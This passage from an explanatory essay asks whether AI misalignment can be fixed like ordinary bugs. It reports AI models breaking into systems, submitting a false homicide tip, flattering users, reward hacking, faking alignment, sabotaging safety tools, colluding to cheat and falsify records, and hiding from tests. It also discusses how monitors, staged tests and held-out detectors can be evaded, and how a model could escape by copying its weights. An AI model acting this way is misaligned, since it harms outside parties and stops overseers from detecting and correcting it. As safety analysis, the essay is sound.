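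These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the models kept trying to complete the exercise by harmful means rather than making the scattered, aimless errors one might expect over that time. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, and describes the problem as recklessness and a tendency to misread evidence that the targets were real. But incidents that end in a break-in are a biased sample, because a model that acts aimlessly for 20 hours is less likely to break into anything.

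### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct a consistent fault in GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and did so within days. An update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

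The fault probably came from the training objective. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

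Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A habit of flattery may not amount to a goal, but OpenAI did not intend the behaviour, and its written guidelines discouraged it.

The case meets most of the conditions for correcting a static fault. The behaviour was conspicuous, and somebody was bound to notice it because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could replace it for everybody. It restored a version that people had already used, so the correction was unlikely to add new faults. The model did nothing to prevent its withdrawal. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after an outage.

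OpenAI's tests before release did much worse. The update generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. In the usual model of software testing, any failure that occurs counts against the program. Here many users probably gave the flattering answers a thumbs-up, so a larger trial of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

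Going back to the old version also couldn't undo what people had done on the model's advice. Some researchers think the first failure of a much more capable system could be impossible to recover from.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic took far longer to notice some of its models' failures because nobody present knew what had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so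 outsiders can't tell how common they are.

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip, claiming it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

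Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

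One of the four break-ins, in January 2026, went unnoticed for even longer, until Anthropic found it in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 records of model activity had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

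The faults still look static. Haiku 4.5 didn't hide the tip, and Anthropic says the models in the break-ins never tried to conceal what they had done. But a static fault does harm until someone notices it. Ordinary users can tell when a chatbot flatters them, but when a model works alone for hours, the only account of its mistake may be in one record among millions.

Anthropic first switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This protects other people's websites without repairing the model first, much as an owner can protect an abandoned program by isolating it. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Most of the cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This fault may be harder to remove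 cleanly, because persistence is often useful when the obstacle is an ordinary bug.

### Faults without a location

Because a model's faults are spread through learned behaviour, they can be hard to trace. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause, but found that adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced the problem. A developer can therefore make a fault rarer without knowing its cause, but will then find it hard to tell whether the fault is gone or the tests no longer trigger it.

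Changes to a model can also cause faults in combination. OpenAI often tests many small changes separately and then merges them into one update. The changes in the update that made GPT-4o flatter users had each looked beneficial. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. A developer only has to test the combination it intends to release, but if that combination causes a fault, finding which changes are responsible may mean testing many other combinations.

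Training for one purpose can alter behaviour that seems unrelated. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which researchers trained a model on real programming exercises used in developing Claude. The paper was about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. The model was experimental, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

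The experiment suggests that a repair to a model can have wider side effects than a repair to one file of a program. Under the earlier arithmetic, correction stops working if each repair adds as many faults as it removes. The ratio of added to removed faults is hard to estimate for a model, because the added faults may be in behaviour that nobody thought to test. Retraining may also favour misbehaviour that the tests fail to detect, which would make misalignment less like a static fault.

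### Restarting the testing clock

When a developer replaces a model with a newly trained one, some of the earlier testing is still useful because the developer can rerun the old tests. Anthropic did this when it tried newer models on a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. But the new model may also have faults that its predecessor lacked, and the developer has to start from scratch in finding those.

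Rapid progress gives developers a reason to replace their models more often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026).

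Suppose a developer can check 10,000 hours of a model's work each month. The table shows how much testing will count towards each model by the time it is replaced, once that total has levelled off from one model to the next. The total depends on how much of the earlier testing still counts.

| Months between releases | None of it counts | Half still counts after each release | Half still counts after each year |
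|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120,000 hours | 240,000 hours | 240,000 hours |
| 7 | 70,000 | 140,000 | 210,000 |
| 3.6 | 36,000 | 72,000 | 192,000 |
| 1.8 | 18,000 | 36,000 | 182,000 |

If each release halves the value of earlier testing, going from yearly releases to one every 3.6 months cuts the total value of that testing by 70%. Under the *K*/*t* law, each model would then fail about 3.3 times as often at the end of its life. To compensate, the developer would have to check 3.3 times as much work each month or preserve about 85% of the value of earlier testing at each release.

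But each release may change less when releases are more frequent. If testing loses half its value over a year regardless of the number of releases, the same change cuts the total by only 20%. The loss probably varies from release to release. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

Longer tasks also make testing slower. METR found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. A developer who can check 36,000 hours' worth of skilled human work could check about 1,333 tasks of that length. If time horizons keep growing at the present rate for a year, the same effort would cover only 133 tasks at the new limit. The chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one task in 1,000 would fall from 74% to 12%. AI tools could offset some of this by checking more work, if they recognise the failures.

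The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, the tasks that developers have to check are lengthening more slowly than the example assumes.

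Some kinds of testing will stay plentiful however often developers release new models. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 used it for ten minutes a week, their use came to about 83 million hours a week. A fault that occurs on average once per million hours of use would have appeared about 83 times a week. So users can find a popular model's conspicuous faults even if its developer replaces it after a month.

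Ordinary use helps much less with faults that people don't recognise as failures, or with harm that builds up slowly. If a harmful habit takes a year to show and a new model is released every 3.6 months, the developer will have released three more models by then, and may have trained them all in the same way.

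## AI misalignment that adapts to correction

Training a model to stop misbehaving acts on the misbehaviour its developer has noticed. Unnoticed misbehaviour is more likely to survive, as resistant bacteria are when a patient takes an antibiotic. A capable enough model might also work out what its overseers are looking for and avoid doing it in front of them. Either way, correction can change what kind of faults remain as well as how many.

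### Training against what the tests detect

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its tasks. The misbehaviour is visible in 9% of tasks, where the developer's tests usually detect it, and hidden in 1%, where the tests usually miss it. Each round of training removes 90% of the visible misbehaviour and 5% of the hidden misbehaviour.

| Rounds of training | Visible | Hidden | Total | Hidden share of the total |
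|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.85% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.90% | 0.99% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.009% | 0.86% | 0.87% | 99% |

Three rounds of training cut the total from 10% to about 1%, but nearly all of what remains is hidden. The developer will think the training worked better than it did. If the tests detect the same shares that the training removes, the measured rate falls about 160-fold, while the true rate falls less than twelvefold. A fourth round would remove only 6% of what remains.

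The training has still done some good, since even the hidden misbehaviour is slightly rarer. How much good depends on how harmful hidden cases are compared with visible ones. If each hidden case were 20 times as harmful as a visible one, three rounds would reduce the total harm by about 41%.

In ordinary software, faults that rarely appear in realistic tests rarely cause trouble in use. But an AI model may behave differently when it is tested, so faults that rarely appear in tests can be common in use.

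Hidden misbehaviour can also grow if training rewards it. Suppose that cheating earns a higher score whenever the developer fails to notice it, and that this makes hidden cheating 50% more common in each round. After three rounds, it would affect 2.9% of tasks instead of 0.86%. Hidden cheating would then be spreading as resistant bacteria do once a drug has killed their competitors. Without such a reward, it does not grow to replace the visible misbehaviour that has been removed.

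### Which motivations training favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a model's motives. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that pattern.

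Suppose a model learns to program by trying to pass tests, and one test in ten contains a mistake that makes correct programs fail it. A pattern in the model that aims to write correct programs passes nine tests in ten, while one that aims to pass tests can add a special case for the faulty test and pass all ten. Training therefore favours the aim of passing tests, although the developer wanted correct programs.

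A model could earn the highest score with any of several very different motives. It might have a mixture of narrow drives, each suited to certain tasks. It might be a reward-seeker, which wants the score itself. Or it might be a schemer, which wants something else in the long run, such as power, and behaves well so that people will use it.

These motives would respond differently to correction. A developer can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, in what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test". A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developer will then try to train it not to. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because accepting would make it less likely to be deployed. If developers reject every model that accepts, they remove the reward-seekers and may keep the schemers.

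Even so, training may not usually select for schemers. They can mistake a test for a real opportunity and give themselves away. Reasoning about a distant goal also takes time, which training may penalise, and the scheming may fade if the model never needs it during training. But many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which gives training more ways to produce it. The behavioral selection model identifies these considerations but doesn't establish how much each one matters.

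It also describes pressures on a model, which don't always take full effect during training. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned earlier from human writing. The order of events may matter too, since a model penalised early for an obvious trick may never discover a subtle version. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the original account left out the important question of how a model's own reflection might change its motives.

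### What safety training left behind

Anthropic's November 2025 experiment gives some evidence of this selective survival. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming exercises, and after it learned to cheat, it also turned to deception and sabotage. When they later asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

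The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one such answer. The model reasoned that its real aim was to break into Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

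Anthropic tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards responses people prefer. Afterwards the model seemed aligned in conversation but was still misaligned in programming tasks. This may have happened because training on conversations had little effect on what it did while programming, not because it hid anything on purpose. Even so, a developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the correction had worked.

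Giving the model permission to cheat worked better. Researchers did this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes cheating acceptable. One version asked the model to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help people understand the exercises. The model cheated as much as before, but it was no more prone to sabotage or deception than a model that had never learned to cheat. Strict warnings against cheating made the other misbehaviour much worse.

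Anthropic's explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to associate success with breaking rules in general. If the instructions allow cheating, the model learns a trick without that association. Unlike training against detected cheating, this method changes what the model learns from each success, so it is useful against cheating that nobody detects.

Inoculation prompting teaches a model to cheat more when the prompt asks for cheating outright. A milder prompt, which said the task was only to make the grading program pass, limited the wider damage just as well. In related experiments, Anthropic sometimes found that repeating the training data more times weakened the method's effect. Anthropic uses the method in training Claude as a backstop against cheating that its other measures miss.

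Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied the same problem in a much larger model. They trained it in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader.

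Yet the model seemed aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task. It therefore looks more like a reward-seeker than a schemer. Even so, ordinary alignment tests gave very little sign of what it would do in the security exercises, so a misaligned model can pass such tests without a secret long-term plan.

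### Where the comparison with bacteria fails

Bacteria depend on random mutations, but AI training usually follows gradients. It calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters together. This can remove a detected fault much faster than random variation could. It can also find a way around a test faster, if the smallest change that satisfies the test is one that hides the fault.

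Developers also control much of the variation, whereas doctors don't control which mutations arise in a patient. Developers choose the exercises, the instructions and the scoring, and they can remove an exercise that rewards cheating.

A developer can also restore an earlier version of a model, whereas a doctor can't return an infection to its state before the first dose. The model Qi and colleagues started with, which hadn't yet learned to cheat, never made an unauthorised attack in their tests. Restoring that version would remove the fault, but also any useful skills the model had learned since. The developer would first have to notice the fault and know which version was free of it.

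Finally, developers can keep some of their tests out of training. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of how much this can help. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only at the end, throws away any model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is because, out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones would pass.

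If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, the chance may stay at about 10%. MacDermott assumes that a small change can make a detectably misaligned model undetectably misaligned. Training then makes that change, and nearly every model passes. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, the 10% is a guess about which path training would take.

Keeping the test in reserve is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The approach also depends on a decent test. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. A second test can help a great deal. If two independent tests are each as good as the one in the earlier example, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned.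 As with drug combinations, the benefit shrinks if the same fault can escape both tests.

A commenter raised the more serious problem that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes gets an aligned one only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. So people judging a model that passed need to know how many earlier ones failed.

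Developers also adjust their training after each failure, which gradually turns a test held back from training into a training target. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott that training and testing were never fully separate, because ordinary training objectives already overlap with tests of alignment. It recommends using some tests in training and holding others back. Researchers could check which ones to hold back by training a model against one detection method and measuring how much worse the others then perform.

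### Covert behaviour and evaluation awareness

Selection can leave hidden faults in a model that has no information about its overseers. A model with that information could cause a different problem by behaving well only when it predicts that they are watching. *When is misalignment just a bug* argues that many kinds of misalignment overlap with ordinary bugs, but that strategic deception does not resemble one.

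OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, made the best-known attempt to train such behaviour away. They measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, and found some in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

The researchers then taught two OpenAI models to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report any conflict it can't resolve. The researchers tested the trained models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

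The training helped less in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is the model claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done. The rate of deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of covert action is 8%. If training raises the share of tests it recognises to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model still acts covertly 10% of the time outside tests.

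The researchers found signs of this effect. Their training made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, and so did ordinary training unrelated to scheming. In one experimental model, this awareness rose from 2% to 20% during ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning raised the rate of scheming from 13% to 24%, while adding them reduced it by a quarter.

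These effects are much smaller than the thirtyfold fall in covert actions, which suggests that the training did more than teach the models to spot tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and editing that reasoning may not remove the recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, told Wiblin in September 2025 that the period in which models are capable enough to scheme but cannot yet hide it completely is ending.

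OpenAI points out that if scheming disappears from tests, training may have removed it or taught the model to conceal it, and the model's outward behavior would look the same either way. Researchers therefore need evidence about why a model behaves well, such as its written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

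A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor without the model planning it. When Anthropic examined the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, it found that some of its new monitors would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the target as only a simulation. Monitors that could block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### The comparison with computer security

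*AI safety mindset*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2017, argues that work on AI needs much the same caution as computer security. The one difference is that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. The page calls that a large "if", because keeping a very capable system from becoming an adversary may be about as hard as defending against one.

*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* argues that an AI system can put pressure on its safeguards without being hostile. Developers rely on assumptions, for instance that the training data contain nothing dangerous or that a final test would reveal any problem. A system built to work out what is true will tend to discover where those assumptions are false. If developers delete a dangerous fact from the data, a capable system may infer it from the gap. *Truth and advantage* extends the argument to models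 in use, which may come across evidence for a conclusion that training taught them to avoid.

This explains how a model could find the weak points in its safeguards, but it would also need a reason to exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla repaired them as a result. Even if training itself doesn't plan against the people correcting the model, as Pope argued, it could produce a model that has a reason to exploit weak points, which might be as ordinary as getting a high score.

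### Would this work on you?

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that AI alignment should resemble aviation safety. There is no grand theory of why aircraft crash, so engineers find and fix particular problems, such as metal fatigue. They also test in advance and build in redundancy. Decker expects the same approach to work for AI, and doubts that researchers will learn anything deep about future systems before they can work with them.

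The writer Scott Alexander replied with a satire in which Decker falls into Hell and demons enslave him. The demons are strong but slow and not very clever. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing both. The roughly ten thousand demons then decide to make ten million superhumanly strong copies of Decker and his friends. Decker asks how they will prevent a revolt. They answer that beatings have always worked and that they will deal with new problems as they arise. When he suggests that the copies might obey only until they are strong enough to win, a demon beats him for thinking it.

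The satire distinguishes a prisoner who behaves because he has come to agree with his captors from one who behaves because he can't yet defeat them. Both would pass a test of obedience, so good behaviour while the captors are stronger is weak evidence about what happens later. Aircraft don't pose this problem, because a repaired engine doesn't choose when to fail.

One objection is that Decker already loves freedom before his first beating, while a model gets its aims from training. Training also changes the model itself, whereas a beating only changes what a prisoner expects. Alexander answers that nobody knows in detail what training changes. A child punished for stealing biscuits may learn that stealing is wrong, or may learn not to get caught. If developers reward success on impossible tasks and punish only the cheating they detect, a model may well learn to avoid detection.

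Alexander's main evidence that models are not simply like aircraft is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which METR investigated. About 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models, which were supposed to work separately on security exercises, set up a shared message board. They discovered that some exercises were impossible and cooperated to cheat. Several hundred joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the program that scored them. METR found that 96 had falsified records of their actions.

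These models had already been through ordinary alignment training. They believed that the scorer would inspect how they had obtained their answers, and they were reacting to that check. But they took few steps to hide from people and seemed almost uninterested in what people might do. The incident is good evidence that models can work around a safeguard they know about, but much weaker evidence that they were waiting for a chance to act against their developers. Alexander also acknowledges research suggesting that misalignment learned from this kind of training doesn't immediately spread to very different tasks, as with the model that looked aligned whenever it had no grader to satisfy.

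### A first failure that could be final

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* explains that they think aligning an AI far more intelligent than people combines the difficulties of launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor safely and securing a computer system. Engineers usually can't reach a probe to repair it after launch, a reactor can get out of control faster than its operators can respond, and attackers look for the cases that a computer's designers overlooked. If the AI is misaligned and able to defeat everybody who might correct it, people might not get another chance after the first failure.

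The claim matters for correction because ordinary debugging needs failures to learn from. In the earlier example of the *K*/*t* law, each tenfold gain in reliability took about 100 failures. Suppose one serious failure in 500 prevents any further repair, however good the earlier repairs were. A developer then has an 82% chance of surviving the 100 failures needed for one tenfold gain, and a 55% chance of surviving the 300 needed for three.

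People who expect correction to work can reply that the first failure need not be a dangerous one. Less capable models fail earlier and less harmfully, as OpenAI's did in July, and developers can study what went wrong. If abilities grow gradually, there may be many such warnings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside experts who investigated the July incident, thought it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. That is alarming, but people saw something serious while they could still respond.

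The warnings help only if their lessons still hold for a system that could win. A weaker model may reveal its aims because it can't judge when it is safe to act on them, and a stronger one may not make that mistake. In an online exchange about detecting misalignment, one participant suggested that if models learn to fool a detection method, researchers can keep improving the method until it is harder to fool. Another answered that researchers mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or had just trained away the signal. Both agreed that this trial and error is possible but that researchers would have to constantly doubt their own results.

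The first-failure argument is therefore strongest for a system that can prevent correction and has a reason to. It doesn't show that training will produce such a system, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that separately. They think that human values are a tiny target among possible goals and that current training methods can't aim at it accurately.

### An opponent that people can copy and rerun

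A misaligned model under its developer's control would be a very unusual attacker, because the developer can copy it, return the copy to roughly the situation before it misbehaved and see whether a different safeguard would have prevented the misbehavior. The police can't run this kind of test on a burglar to find out whether a brighter street light would have prevented a burglary.

After the break-ins, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence in front of them. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggested that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that suited its task.

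Rerunning a model can also show that its good behaviour was only luck. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but in most reruns it carried on. Investigators can't rerun a human attacker, so they would have had only the one reassuring case.

Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model has much less control over this activity than over what it writes, so it would be harder to fake, although the inspection methods are still unreliable. In Anthropic's investigation, these methods gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Its developers could discover this only because they were able to ask the same questions under different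 conditions.

A developer can also use copies of a model to stage fake opportunities for misbehaviour. Suppose a scheming model acts only when it thinks an opportunity is real, and mistakes one staged opportunity in ten for a real one. Fifty independent tests would have a 99.5% chance of catching it. If it gets better at telling staged opportunities from real ones and mistakes only one in 1,000, the same fifty tests would have a 5% chance. Running thousands of tests would help, but not if all the staged opportunities share some detail that gives them away. Training the model on the tests it failed could also teach it to recognise later ones.

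A weaker opponent can sometimes beat a more capable system. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit mistakes made by KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. Training the program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo 97% of the time. Overseers might likewise find weaknesses in a model that outperforms them in most ways, but a misaligned model could also look for weaknesses in the AI systems that monitor it.

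The overseers have these advantages only while they control the model and its copies. A schemer would have a reason to copy its parameters to a computer that its developer doesn't monitor. The developer could still study the original, but could no longer retrain, replace or switch off the escaped copy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never discussed copying their parameters to such a computer, and they probably couldn't have done it.
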